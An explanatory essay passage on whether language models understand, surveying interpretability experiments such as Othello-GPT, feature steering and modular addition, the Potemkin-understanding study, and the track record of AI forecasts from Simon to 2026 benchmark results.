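In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts by a model it had not made public, announcing them in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. Many come with proofs in Lean, a formal language in which a computer can check every step. The Next Web reported OpenAI's warning that results without such proofs could contain errors. Those results are best treated as claims until mathematicians have examined them.

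Even if every manuscript is correct, none of this refutes Lucas or Penrose. Lucas expected machines to produce many arithmetical truths better than people do. A proof in Lean is a proof inside a formal system, so a machine could produce any number of them without proving that system's Gödel sentence. Lucas's test is whether the model could prove the Gödel sentence of the system that describes the model itself. But language models sometimes contradict themselves, and nobody knows how to describe one as a consistent formal system, so nobody can construct the Gödel sentence that the test requires.

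The manuscripts are stronger evidence against the idea that machines can't do original mathematics. Feferman was surely right that nobody finds difficult proofs by listing all possible ones, and there are far too many for a computer to list either. A model that finds new proofs must therefore have some way of choosing promising steps. Landgrebe and Smith can point out that mathematics, unlike most conversations, has fixed rules and answers that a program can check. Success in mathematics is therefore weak evidence about how a machine would do in a negotiation or a friendship.

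Feferman also thought that mathematicians rely on an understanding that machines can't share. A Lean proof shows that a theorem follows from the axioms, whoever or whatever found the proof. If a model found it, the proof doesn't show whether the model grasped why the theorem is true or found the steps some other way. To investigate that, researchers would have to change the problem and see what the model can still do, or examine its internal states while it works.

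## Experiments on understanding in language models

No experiment on a language model could refute Searle's argument, because it covers every program. But a particular program may not fit his description of the room, where one squiggle merely follows another. If a language model does fit that description, its internal states should record little more than which words tend to follow which, and researchers can test this.

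Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, describe a sceptical view that a model works like an enormous table of word counts, completing "The best pet is a" with "dog" because "dog" came next most often in its training text. The rival view is that training also produces internal states that correspond to the things the text is about, and that the model uses these states to predict the next word.

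Both kinds of model could answer familiar questions equally well, so researchers test models on cases that weren't in the training data and search their internal states for information about the subject of the text. Finding this information doesn't show that the model uses it, so the most informative experiments change an internal state and check whether the output changes to match.

### A network that learned Othello

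A board game is a convenient test because researchers can describe its whole world exactly. Li, Hopkins and colleagues used Othello in *Emergent World Representations* (2022). In this game, two players take turns placing discs on an 8 × 8 board. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a line between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour. A disc can change colour many times in a game, so the list of moves doesn't directly show its current colour.

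Li and colleagues trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, to predict the next move in a game of Othello from the moves so far. They trained it on 20 million games of random legal moves. Its vocabulary was 60 tokens, one for each square where a player can place a disc. The researchers did not give it the rules or a picture of the board, or tell it which squares are next to each other.

After training, the move the model rated most likely was illegal only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. There are far too many possible games to memorise, but the researchers still checked for memorisation by training another copy without any games that began with C5, one of the four possible opening moves. That copy's error rate was only 0.02%.

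They then looked for the board inside the network. A language model has many layers, each of which turns a list of numbers, called activations, into another list for the next layer. A *probe* is a separate program that researchers train to predict some fact from these activations, such as whether square D4 is empty, black or white. The simplest kind is a linear probe, which calculates

w·x + b = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b,

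where x is the list of activations, and w and b are numbers that the probe learns. A high score means that the fact is probably true.

Linear probes got at least 20% of the squares wrong, while a more flexible probe got only 1.7% wrong at the best layer. The same kind of probe got about 26% wrong on an untrained network, so the trained network must have done most of the computation needed to work out the board, rather than the probe doing it from traces of the moves.

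*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) shows why the linear probes had failed. As Beckmann and Queloz explain, the earlier probes looked for black and white discs, but the network tracked which discs belonged to the player about to move. Once the researchers labelled discs "mine" and "yours", linear probes recovered the board almost perfectly. This representation is efficient because the rule about trapping discs is the same for both players, so the network needs to learn it only once.

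In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) repeated the work with seven language models, including Llama 2 and Mistral. All seven learned similar features of the board. A test that matched these features to the board without labelled examples reached up to 99% accuracy.

### Changing the board inside the network

Li and colleagues also tested whether Othello-GPT used its internal board. They chose a square and adjusted the activations in small steps:

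x′ = x − α ∂L/∂x.

Here L measures how far the probe's reading is from the target board, and α is the step size. Once the probe's reading of the chosen square had changed, for example from white to black, the researchers let the network continue from the new activations. They had to repeat the change in later layers because the network partly restored the original board from information in earlier layers.

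If the network used the board, it should now have predicted the legal moves on the altered board. The researchers tried 1,000 positions that could occur in a game and 1,000 that could not. They counted as errors every illegal move the network predicted and every legal move it missed. It averaged 0.12 errors in the possible positions and 0.06 in the impossible ones. Without the changes to the activations, it would have averaged 2.68 and 2.59 errors on the same altered boards.

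The impossible positions are especially good evidence because no sequence of legal moves leads to them, so the network can't have learned from its training games which moves usually follow them. Beckmann and Queloz repeat Li's comparison to a crow that listens to people calling out their Othello moves and begins to call out legal moves itself. Someone finds seeds on the crow's perch, arranged like the board. When that person rearranges the seeds, the crow calls out a move that is legal only in the new arrangement.

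However, Nanda and colleagues found that the network seemed to rely on its board less towards the end of a game, perhaps because simpler rules are enough when few empty squares are left.

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested whether networks trained on Othello also use the board when they learn something new. They gave every board position an arbitrary label, 0 or 1, and briefly trained each network further on 100 examples. If a network relies on the board, it should give the same label to two sequences of moves that lead to the same position. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative, a network of the same general type as Othello-GPT scored 0.70, and a network with no previous training on Othello scored 0.71.

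The trained network was also worse at giving different positions different labels, particularly when two positions had the same legal moves. It seems to have represented little beyond what it needed to choose legal moves. But the earlier training helped with some new tasks. When Vafa and colleagues trained networks to report which colour had more discs, the one already trained on Othello moves was right 96% of the time, compared with 75% for the one without that training.

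### Concepts and chains of facts

Othello-GPT deals only with Othello, while an ordinary language model has to deal with almost everything people write about. In 2024 Anthropic, which makes the language model Claude, searched Claude 3 Sonnet for *features*, patterns in the activations that correspond to something in the text. One feature became active when the text mentioned the Golden Gate Bridge, by name or as "the colored bridge in SF". It also responded to mentions of the bridge in other languages and to pictures of it, but only weakly to similar bridges.

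The researchers then set this feature to ten times its normal maximum. When asked about its physical form, Claude answered that it was the Golden Gate Bridge. The feature therefore affected what the model wrote, and this absurd answer is hard to explain if the feature had nothing to do with that bridge in particular. Beckmann and Queloz acknowledge that researchers still debate how reliably the usual method for finding features identifies the ones a model really uses.

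In 2025 another team at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku completed the sentence "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with the correct answer, "Austin". The model could have produced this answer because Dallas and Austin often occur together in text, or it could have identified the state as Texas and then found its capital. The team found that features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for capitals to make "Austin" the likely next word. When the team replaced the Texas features with California features, the model produced "Sacramento".

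The researchers also found a more direct link from Dallas to Austin, so the model used an association and a two-step inference at the same time. To trace these links, they had to replace parts of the model with a more readable approximation, and they got a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The Texas example therefore shows that a model can reason through an intermediate fact, but not how often it does.

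Schank's program SAM could also supply missing facts, but only because his team had written the connections into its scripts. Claude learned the link between Dallas and Texas from examples and could combine it with a separate link between states and their capitals.

### From memorised sums to a method

A model could hold many correct facts without having a general method that covers them. Beckmann and Queloz's clearest example of a network finding such a method comes from a 2023 experiment by Nanda and others on modular addition, in which numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock. On a twelve-hour clock, 9 + 5 = 2. The experiment used 113 numbers instead of twelve.

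There are 113 × 113 = 12,769 such sums, and the researchers trained a small network on some of them. It soon got all the training sums right but did badly on the rest, as if it had memorised the answers. After about 10,000 passes through the training sums, its accuracy on the others rose to nearly 100%. This happened only when the researchers penalised large values in the network's parameters, which favoured a compact method over a long list of answers.

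The network had learned to turn each number into an angle and to add the angles:

1. Represent a by the sine and cosine of the angle 2πka/113, where k determines how fast the angle goes round the circle. Do the same for b.
2. Combine them using the school formula cos(A + B) = cos A cos B − sin A sin B, together with the matching formula for sines.
3. Give each possible answer c the score cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113), which is highest when c is the right answer.
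4. Do this for several values of k and add up the scores.

The last step is necessary because a single circle can't separate the right answer clearly from some of the wrong ones. For 55 + 71, two example values of k give these scores:

| Possible answer | k = 1 | k = 40 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 (correct) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 14 | 1.00 | −0.61 | 0.39 |
| 61 | −0.89 | 1.00 | 0.11 |

To two decimal places, the slow circle gives 13 and 14 the same score, and the fast circle gives 13 and 61 the same score. Only 13 gets the full score on both. With two circles, some other answers still come close, but the network used five, which separated the right answer more clearly.

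The researchers removed either this mechanism or everything else to see how much each part contributed. The general method had developed gradually while the network still relied on memorised answers. The sudden improvement came later, as training removed those answers. So a network's test scores can stay poor for a long time while it learns a method that will eventually solve the whole problem.

This network only added numbers on one circle. Beckmann and Queloz cite evidence that large language models use several such circles for ordinary addition, so the method isn't limited to a laboratory example. But a language model has many other things to learn, and it may not find an equally neat method for each.

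### Orbits without gravity

Kepler described the planets' orbits as ellipses in the seventeenth century. Newton later explained these orbits with a law of gravity that also applies to many other phenomena. Vafa and colleagues drew on this history to test whether a network that predicts orbits well has learned Newton's law.

They trained a network with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated solar systems. It predicted where the planets would go in new systems with an R² above 0.9999, where an R² of 1 means that the predictions account for all the variation. They then trained it further to predict the force on each planet. By Newton's law,

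F = G m₁m₂ / r²,

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and its sun, r is the distance between them, and G is a constant. A network that already used this law to predict orbits should have needed only a few examples to learn the forces. But after seeing 1% of the forces in our own solar system, it predicted the rest poorly.

In a larger test with 10,000 solar systems, Vafa and colleagues took the network's predicted forces in five samples and used a program that searches for a short formula to fit each set of numbers. The program produced five different formulas, including F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m₁)). When they applied the same procedure to a simple model with direct access to the masses, positions and velocities, it found Newton's law every time.

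Vafa and colleagues concluded that the network behaved as if it made up a different law for each sample. The network may not have used the formulas, because a program that searches for a short formula will return one even if the predictions follow no simple rule. The test was also difficult because a light planet's orbit hardly depends on the planet's mass, so nobody could calculate the force from the planet's positions alone. The researchers allowed for this by giving the network two of the forces from each test system. Even so, it should have learned that the force gets weaker with distance, and three of the five formulas don't include distance.

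They also ran a small test on the language models o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose training text must have included Newton's law many times. For each of five solar systems, the models received 450 positions and the force at ten of them, and had to predict the force at the others. The instructions called the forces "outcomes" without explaining what they were, so the models had to recognise gravity unprompted. Most of the results were poor. The models could presumably have stated Newton's law if asked, but they mostly failed to recognise that it applied.

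### Kepler or Newton

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, found that the orbit network had failed partly because of how it received the positions. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and given each interval its own token, so at the start of training two neighbouring intervals were as unrelated as two arbitrary words. The trained network had recovered the order of the intervals only roughly, and without accurate positions it couldn't calculate accurate distances.

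Liu and colleagues gave their networks ordinary coordinates instead of tokens. Small errors built up until some predicted planets fell into the sun or flew off into space, so the researchers added random errors to the positions during training. The networks learned to correct these errors and predicted orbits better than networks that used tokens.

They then varied how many earlier positions the network could use. Newton's law needs only two. If rᵢ is the planet's current position and Δt is a short interval of time, the next position is approximately

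rᵢ₊₁ ≈ 2rᵢ − rᵢ₋₁ + aᵢ(Δt)².

The first two terms continue the planet's recent motion in a straight line, and aᵢ is its acceleration due to gravity. A network given only two positions therefore has to compute something equivalent to the acceleration, while one given a hundred can fit an ellipse to them and continue the curve.

The networks did what this suggests. These are the approximate R² values for linear probes:

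| Earlier positions available | Gravitational force | Shape and direction of the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | 0.9 |
| 100 | 0.9 | 0.998 |

So the same kind of network can learn something like Newton's account or something like Kepler's, depending on how its designers set it up. This is a good reply to the claim that predicting sequences can never produce a representation of force, but it doesn't overturn Vafa and colleagues' result. All of Liu and colleagues' planets orbited a sun of the same mass, so the force depended only on position, whereas Vafa and colleagues had varied the sun's mass. Liu and colleagues also showed that a probe could read the force from the network, but they didn't show that the network would use Newton's law in a new task. They chose to give the network two positions because they already knew the law.

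The network that fitted ellipses also made more accurate predictions, because errors in single positions affected it less. Training rewards accurate predictions, so it does not favor Newton's account if Kepler's works better. Liu and colleagues speculate that only a network with Newton's account would handle situations unlike any in its training data.

### Defining a concept and using it

*Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models can define a concept correctly but fail to use it, as a person who has memorised a definition may. In one example, GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, in which alternate lines rhyme. It then completed a poem with a word that didn't rhyme and, when asked, said that the word didn't rhyme.

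Mancoridis and colleagues think exams work for people because people misunderstand things in only a limited number of ways. Someone who thinks a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables will make the same mistake in the definition and in every poem. Let f*(x) be the correct answer to question x about a concept, and f(x) the answer that someone gives. A *keystone* is a set of questions S that only a person who understands the concept would get entirely right. A model has "Potemkin understanding", named after façades that hide the lack of a real village, if

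f(x) = f*(x) for every x in S, but f(x) ≠ f*(x) for some other x.

They used definitions as keystones for 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, such as slant rhyme and the sunk cost fallacy. The seven models they tested, from 2024 and early 2025, gave correct definitions 94.2% of the time. The researchers then looked at how often a model failed to use a concept that it had defined correctly:

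| Task | Failure rate, all models | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decide whether something is an example | 0.55 | 0.47 | 0.66 |
| Produce an example | 0.40 | 0.23 | 0.62 |
| Edit something so that it becomes, or stops being, an example | 0.40 | 0.29 | 0.52 |

The first row uses a different scale, where guessing gives a rate of 1. Guesses would be wrong half the time, so 0.55 means the models were wrong about 27.5% of the time.

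These failures are good evidence that a model can define a concept correctly without being able to use it, but weaker evidence that models fail in a way people never do. Students often recite the definition of a Nash equilibrium and then can't find one, so a correct definition may not show understanding in people either. The rhyme example is stranger, because a person who can explain the pattern and notice the mistake would normally have avoided it. Newer models have overtaken all seven tested, so we can't infer from these rates how often current models fail like this.

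Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly added 36 and 59. The model estimated the size of the total while working out the last digit exactly, but when asked how it had done the sum, it described carrying the one, as children learn to do at school. People can also do things that they explain badly, such as speaking grammatically, so asking for an explanation is a poor test of understanding on its own.

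Researchers have found a similar pattern in tests of whether models can keep track of what people believe. Keller and Eisenmann (2026), in *Understanding Large Language Models*, describe a standard test in which someone finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate" and can't see inside. The correct answer is that she believes it contains chocolate. GPT-4 solved about as many new problems of this type as six-year-olds do. But when Tomer Ullman made the bag transparent in 2023, GPT-3.5 often still answered that she would believe the label.

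This looks like a model repeating a familiar answer without accounting for what has changed. But Pi and others later found that many of the mistakes disappeared when the text stated that a person can see what is inside a transparent bag. The models apparently could represent what someone believed, but often failed to infer what she could see. A wrong answer can therefore have several explanations, and researchers need to test further variations to tell which is right.

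### Three levels of understanding

Beckmann and Queloz take understanding to be a grasp of how things are connected. They distinguish three levels according to what a model connects, which helps to explain why the experiments seem to disagree:

| Level | What the model needs | Evidence for it | Evidence of its limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conceptual | One internal state for a thing in its many forms | The Golden Gate Bridge feature | Models that define a rhyme scheme and then misuse it |
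| State of the world | Links between features that match the facts, and that change when the facts do | The links from Dallas to Texas to Austin; the Othello board | Othello networks that confuse boards with the same legal moves |
| Principled | A compact method that covers a whole class of facts | Modular addition | Orbits without Newton's law |

A model can reach different levels in different subjects. It may have a general method for addition but only loose associations about another subject. Beckmann and Queloz also found that simple and sophisticated mechanisms operate side by side, as the two routes from Dallas to Austin did. This makes a model less trustworthy than its best answers suggest, because we can't tell from a correct answer which mechanism produced it.

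They add that the network's method for modular addition stopped developing when training ended. They call this *crystallised* understanding, as opposed to *fluid* understanding, which would let a model discover a new principle while it works on a problem. A child who understood the arithmetic of a twelve-hour clock could soon apply it to the seven days of the week. But even the network in their best example could add only on a circle of 113 numbers, so it had a principle for those sums but did not understand modular addition in general.

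In the orbit experiments, a network that uses ellipses has a kind of principle, because an ellipse connects all the positions in an orbit. But it lacks Newton's principle, which connects orbits with forces. Whether a model has principled understanding therefore depends partly on which facts we expect the principle to cover.

The levels are a good way to describe how a model works. They count as levels of *understanding* only if Beckmann and Queloz are right that understanding consists of making and using connections. People who disagree about meaning will also disagree about that claim.

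### Three readings of the same results

Searle could accept every measurement and still deny that the model understands anything. The man in the room could do all of Othello-GPT's arithmetic by hand, including the steps that keep track of the board, without knowing that anyone was playing a game. If someone altered his numbers halfway through, he would hand out a different move and still understand nothing. Searle would add that it is the researchers who decide that a certain pattern stands for square D4. They do supply the name, but the pattern affects which moves the network predicts whether or not anyone has named it. The results therefore leave his argument intact but make his description of the program look too simple. Besides producing one symbol after another, a language model has internal states that track the things the symbols are about.

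These experiments matter most to a conceptual role theorist, because on this theory the links between a model's internal states can give them meaning. The path from Dallas through Texas to Austin is the kind of link the theory requires, and the switch to Sacramento shows that the model uses it. But if a model links the term "ABAB" to the right definition and the wrong poems, the term's role in the model only partly matches its role for a competent reader. The theorist could say that the model has part of the concept, or a slightly different concept, and that it would have the full one if its definitions, judgements and poems agreed.

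Someone who thinks symbols need grounding would ask what connects these internal states to anything outside the model. Othello-GPT's internal board has the right structure, but a game played by switching coloured lamps on a wall could produce the same lists of moves, and nothing in the network makes its states about discs rather than lamps. Claude's bridge feature is a better candidate for grounding because it also responds to photographs of the bridge, which depend on the bridge itself. Harnad would still ask whether a robot could use that feature to recognise the real bridge.

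## Forecasts of machine intelligence and their outcomes

Many of AI's advocates gave dates in their forecasts, which can be used to check whether they expected machines to get this far sooner. Examining a language model can show how it works, but not what these advocates expected.

### Simon's four predictions

Simon made the best-known forecasts in a talk to the Operations Research Society of America on 14 November 1957. Simon and Newell (1958) published it as *Heuristic Problem Solving*. They gave computers ten years to do four things:

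| Prediction for 1967 | Outcome |
|---|---|
| A computer will be world chess champion, unless the rules bar it | Deep Blue beat the champion in 1997 |
| A computer will discover and prove an important new theorem | 1996 at the earliest, depending on what counts as important |
| A computer will write music that critics accept as having considerable aesthetic value | No agreed date |
| Most theories in psychology will be computer programs, or statements about them | Never for most theories, though many psychologists came to think of the mind as a computer |

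A contemporary quoted in Chessprogramming Wiki's *Herbert Simon* laughed at Simon's chess prediction because he "knew too much about chess". It came true about thirty years late. According to Gobet, in *Herbert A. Simon (1916–2001)*, Simon was pleased and liked to point out that thirty years instead of ten was a fairly small error, though forty years had actually passed since the talk. He was also disappointed, because Deep Blue had won mainly by brute force and not by the selective search he thought people use, so its win did not confirm the theory of thinking behind his prediction.

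In a mailing list post, *Re: Simon and Newell's classic AI predictions*, Crocker (1997) doubted that Deep Blue's match against Kasparov counted as fulfilling their chess prediction. The match wasn't for the world title, and Deep Blue's designers had tuned the program to beat Kasparov, so it might not have got through the qualifying rounds against other players. The objection was reasonable at the time, but chess programs have long since surpassed every human player.

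The earliest good candidate for the theorem is from 1996. In Boolean algebra, the algebra of "and", "or" and "not", x is always equivalent to "(x or y) and (x or not y)". If + means "or" and n means "not", we can write this as

n(n(x + y) + n(x + n(y))) = x.

Herbert Robbins asked in the 1930s whether the equation now named after him is enough to derive all of Boolean algebra, given that the order and grouping of terms joined by "or" don't matter. McCune (1996) reported in *Robbins Algebras Are Boolean* that EQP, a program developed at Argonne National Laboratory, had automatically found a proof that it is. But Robbins, not EQP, had thought of the statement, and the theorem's importance is debatable. Argonne's *Corrections and Comments on Robbins Story in the NY Times* mentions a few theoretical applications and no known practical ones.

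There may now be a much stronger candidate. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are spread out. Eisenstadt and Metz, in *Anthropic researcher claims AI helped solve 150-year-old Riemann hypothesis*, described the claim as not yet independently verified. They also quoted Andrew Sutherland of MIT, who had checked the proof on his own computer and knew of at least three other mathematicians who had done the same.

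These checks used Lean, which confirms that a proof establishes the statement at the top of the file. As Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* explains, people still have to confirm that this statement is the Riemann hypothesis and that nobody has added an extra assumption. Alpöge hasn't published a version for human readers, because the machine's draft is more than 250,000 pages long. If the proof is correct, nobody will doubt the theorem's importance, though a person stated this one too.

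Simon's music prediction is harder to date because he didn't specify how many critics had to agree. By the 1990s the composer David Cope had a program that wrote pieces in the style of Bach and Chopin, and some listeners mistook them for the composers' own work. But the pieces may owe most of their aesthetic value to the composers they imitated.

Psychologists took up Simon's approach slowly. Gigerenzer and Goldstein, in *Herbert Simon on mind as computer*, give the example of Harvard's Center for Cognitive Studies, which was sympathetic to such ideas but still ran no simulations of thinking in 1969. In the mid-1960s its computer was used for 83 hours in an average week, 56 of them for debugging and maintenance. The idea that the mind is a computer became widely accepted only after personal computers reached psychology laboratories in the late 1970s. Accepting this idea still falls far short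 of writing most theories as programs. Gobet reports that in his last years Simon saw neural networks and neuroscience displacing his kind of psychology.

In emails with Rapaport, Simon called his forecasts "a highly successful exercise in futurology" and said he would make them again (Rapaport and Simon, 1998). He was right that computers could do some things that many people thought only humans could do. But he had predicted this by 1967, and anyone who had relied on that date would have been badly misled.

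### Early success and long delays

Herbert Gelernter's Geometry Theorem Machine of 1959 proved theorems from school geometry. It proved that an isosceles triangle has two equal angles by comparing the triangle with its mirror image. The cybernetician W. Ross Ashby wrote that the greatest mathematicians had missed this proof for 2,000 years, but Dreyfus found that Pappus had known it in about 300 AD. In 1960 Gelernter wrote that hardly any expert would deny that machines would prove interesting theorems in number theory within three years. Dreyfus called this the first forecast short-term enough to have already failed completely.

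Dreyfus found the same pattern in other areas. In 1956 a program at Los Alamos played weak but legal chess on a six-by-six board. Nine years later, he wrote that machines still played badly and that the only apparent improvement was their use of a full-sized board. In translation, researchers had a working mechanical dictionary by 1954, and five US government agencies then spent about $16 million over ten years. By 1963 Anthony Oettinger, who had built the first such dictionary, thought the outlook for high-quality automatic translation was "grim", and his laboratory at Harvard had stopped working on Russian.

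Bar-Hillel thought translation researchers had misjudged their early progress. They had quickly solved many problems and assumed the remaining few would soon follow, but they had solved the easy ones first. He made a similar mistake himself. In 1959 he mocked a colleague's 1957 claim that in two years a machine would be able to read a whole printed page, then passed on an estimate that a reliable print reader was five years away. In 1963 Oettinger saw no prospect of one.

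Forecasts of human-level machines fared no better. In his 1957 talk, Simon expected machines to work on the full range of human problems in a "visible future", but Open Philanthropy (2016) noted in a review of old forecasts that he gave no date. Mitchell (2021), in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, quotes a 1960 version of the forecast, that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. In 1961 Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, expected something close to a science-fiction robot within 10 or 15 years. Minsky wrote in 1967 that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be substantially solved within a generation.

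Governments eventually lost patience with the field. In 1973 the applied mathematician James Lighthill reviewed it for Britain's Science Research Council and found that it had fallen far short of its researchers' promises. He attributed much of the shortfall to the combinatorial explosion, which had also held back chess programs. Each extra step multiplies the number of possibilities, so a method that works in a demonstration may be useless for a real job. *A brief history of AI* (2021) gives a similar explanation for the failures of the period, when most programs succeeded only on toy problems.

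Mitchell reports that a study for the US Department of Defense was just as negative, and that funding fell sharply in both countries. Funding returned in the early 1980s for "expert systems", which applied rules taken from human specialists. In 1984 Drew McDermott warned of an "AI Winter" in which investors would withdraw and researchers would rename their projects. The winter began about five years later, and Mitchell was advised not to mention artificial intelligence when she applied for jobs in 1990. McCarthy admitted that "AI was harder than we thought" at a 2006 meeting for the field's fiftieth anniversary.

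This is strong evidence that the early advocates underestimated the difficulty of the tasks. The tasks were still possible, since machines now translate, read printed pages and prove theorems in number theory.

### Ninety-five dated forecasts

A list of famous mistakes could be misleading, since people remember the most embarrassing forecasts. Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute therefore searched more systematically and collected 257 predictions about AI from 1950 to 2012, of which 95 gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong and colleagues found that these dates varied widely. Excluding dates after 2100, the standard deviation was 26 years for experts and 27 for non-experts, so expertise made almost no difference to the spread.

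More than a third of the forecasts put human-level AI between 15 and 25 years after the forecaster was writing. This was true of experts, non-experts and the forecasts that had already failed. The forecasts showed no sign of the "Maes–Garreau law", a suggestion that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from dying.

If people in every decade expect AI in about twenty years, one group may eventually be right without knowing more than the others. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, predicted in 2008 that human-level AI would arrive in the mid-2020s. That now looks much better than Simon's forecast, and Legg may have had good reasons for it. But his prediction was also close to the usual twenty years, so its accuracy alone doesn't show that his method was reliable.

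Armstrong and colleagues think experts forecast machine intelligence badly partly because they get no feedback. Weather forecasters find out the next day whether they were right, but nobody had seen a human-level machine, so nobody could learn from misjudging when one would appear. Armstrong and colleagues also distinguish progress through hard work, which is fairly predictable, from progress that needs a new idea. In 2014 they used the Riemann hypothesis as an example, since it is almost impossible to predict when someone will prove it.

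McCarthy, Minsky, Shannon and Nathaniel Rochester wrote the 1955 proposal for the Dartmouth workshop that gave AI its name. They expected ten men to make a significant advance in two months on problems such as using language and forming abstractions. Armstrong and colleagues consider this one of the most credible forecasts of its day. The four men knew computers well and had a long record of simplifying hard problems until they could solve them. But the IBM 701, which Rochester had designed, had 73,728 bits of memory, enough for about four pages of text. They had no reason yet to doubt that a machine capable of difficult mathematics would soon manage a simple conversation.

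### Moravec's paradox

It is much easier to build a pocket calculator that multiplies large numbers faster than a person can than to build a robot that can carry a full tray through a crowded restaurant. The roboticist Hans Moravec wrote in 1988 that it is comparatively easy to make computers perform like adults on intelligence tests or at draughts, but difficult or impossible to give them the perception and mobility of a one-year-old. This observation is known as Moravec's paradox.

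Moravec explained this by evolution. Animals have been seeing and moving for hundreds of millions of years, and their brains have become extremely good at both. Abstract reasoning is recent, and he called it "the thinnest veneer of human thought". We do the older tasks unconsciously and don't notice how much work they take, so we think algebra, which takes conscious effort, is harder.

Self-driving cars seem to support him. Mitchell cites Elon Musk's 2019 promise that Tesla would have over a million fully self-driving cars on the road within a year. After the announcement about the Riemann hypothesis, Musk declared that superintelligence had arrived. Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, replied on 22 November 2026 that there was still no "level-5" car, one that can drive itself anywhere. He added that most 17-year-olds learn to drive in 20 hours, and that no robot comes close to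 what an eight-year-old can do without training.

NDTV's *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'* (2026) also reports replies to LeCun. One person said that the 17-year-old has had 17 years of training. This is a fair objection to counting only 20 hours, but it is consistent with Moravec's view, since most of what a learner driver needs is the ability to see and move, which she already has. Another reply was that driverless cars already carry paying customers. That makes driving a weaker example than it was in 2020, though a car that works only in some places isn't the level-5 car LeCun was asking for.

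Conversation fits Moravec's paradox less well. In 2021, Mitchell listed it with walking down a crowded pavement among the things that people do without much thought but that are hardest for machines. Language models were holding fluent conversations soon afterwards, while robots still have difficulty walking through crowds. Moravec's explanation can partly account for this, because language evolved much later than vision. Machines also had a huge supply of written language to learn from, and there is no equivalent supply of data for moving a body. So how hard one task is compared with another depends on the available data as well as on how long ago the ability evolved.

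### Mitchell's four fallacies

Mitchell argued that overconfident forecasts come from four mistaken assumptions:

- *Narrow intelligence is on a continuum with general intelligence.* People treat success at one task as a step towards success at all of them, as some did when IBM's Watson won a quiz show.
- *Easy things are easy and hard things are hard.* This is the assumption that Moravec's paradox contradicts.
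- *The lure of wishful mnemonics.* Researchers give programs and tests flattering names. McDermott complained in 1976 that a programmer who calls a procedure "UNDERSTAND" may fool himself. He suggested calling it "G0034" and seeing whether it still seemed to understand anything.
- *Intelligence is all in the brain.* Most AI researchers assume that a machine can do without a body or emotions, whereas Mitchell cites evidence that human thought depends on both.

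The warning about names has held up well. In one of Mitchell's examples, machines beat people on the "General Language Understanding Evaluation" while still lacking many of the abilities its name suggests. The same caution applies to any test with "AGI" in its title.

Events since 2021 have given less support to her other points. One of her examples of the continuum fallacy was the description of the language model GPT-3 as a step towards general intelligence. Its successors use much the same approach and can do a far wider range of tasks, so the description now seems reasonable. Not every narrow success is a first step, since Deep Blue's success at chess led to very little else. But Mitchell's fallacy only shows that we can't assume progress will continue, which is no evidence that it will stop. Language models, which have no bodies, have also done much better than her last point would lead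 us to expect.

### Forecasts that were too cautious

Sceptics have been wrong too, as Dreyfus was about chess and Damper was about programs that could converse in Chinese. Two benchmarks show how quickly machines can now nearly solve a task that was almost impossible for them.

ARC-AGI-3 tests whether a system can learn something new. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) describes how the test places a system in unfamiliar environments without instructions, so that it has to act to find out what the goal is and how everything behaves. People can solve all of these environments. According to the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, leading models scored at most 0.50% when the foundation released it in March 2026. In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7%.

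Astra also scored 99.9% with a different harness, which preserves the model's reasoning from one request to the next, and needed 51.7% fewer actions per level than people did on average. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports criticism that this harness is proprietary and unavailable to OpenAI's rivals, so 62.7% is the fairer figure to compare with March's results. But people also remember what they were thinking a moment ago, so 99.9% may be a better guide to what Astra can do when suitably equipped.

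FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of extremely difficult mathematics problems from the research organisation Epoch AI. The best score was about 5% in July 2025. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* reported that Astra scored 97.6% in September 2026. The two scores aren't strictly comparable, because Epoch had found errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems and replaced the original 50 in this tier with a corrected set of 43. But the errors can't explain much of the rise. Even if 42% of the original problems had been impossible to answer correctly, a score of 5% on the full set would have meant only about 9% on the rest.

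The Forecasting Research Institute surveys AI experts, and it has concluded from recent benchmark results that its median expert is substantially underestimating progress, whereas Simon's generation overestimated it. However, companies can train for a benchmark once it exists, so scores may rise faster than the ability they are supposed to measure. A forecaster who underestimated progress on FrontierMath may still be right to expect slower progress in jobs that no benchmark resembles.

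### Reliability over longer tasks

The research organisation METR times skilled people on a range of tasks, then finds the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, called the model's 50% time horizon. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) put this at 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, from 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, from 2025. Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, reached about 12 hours.

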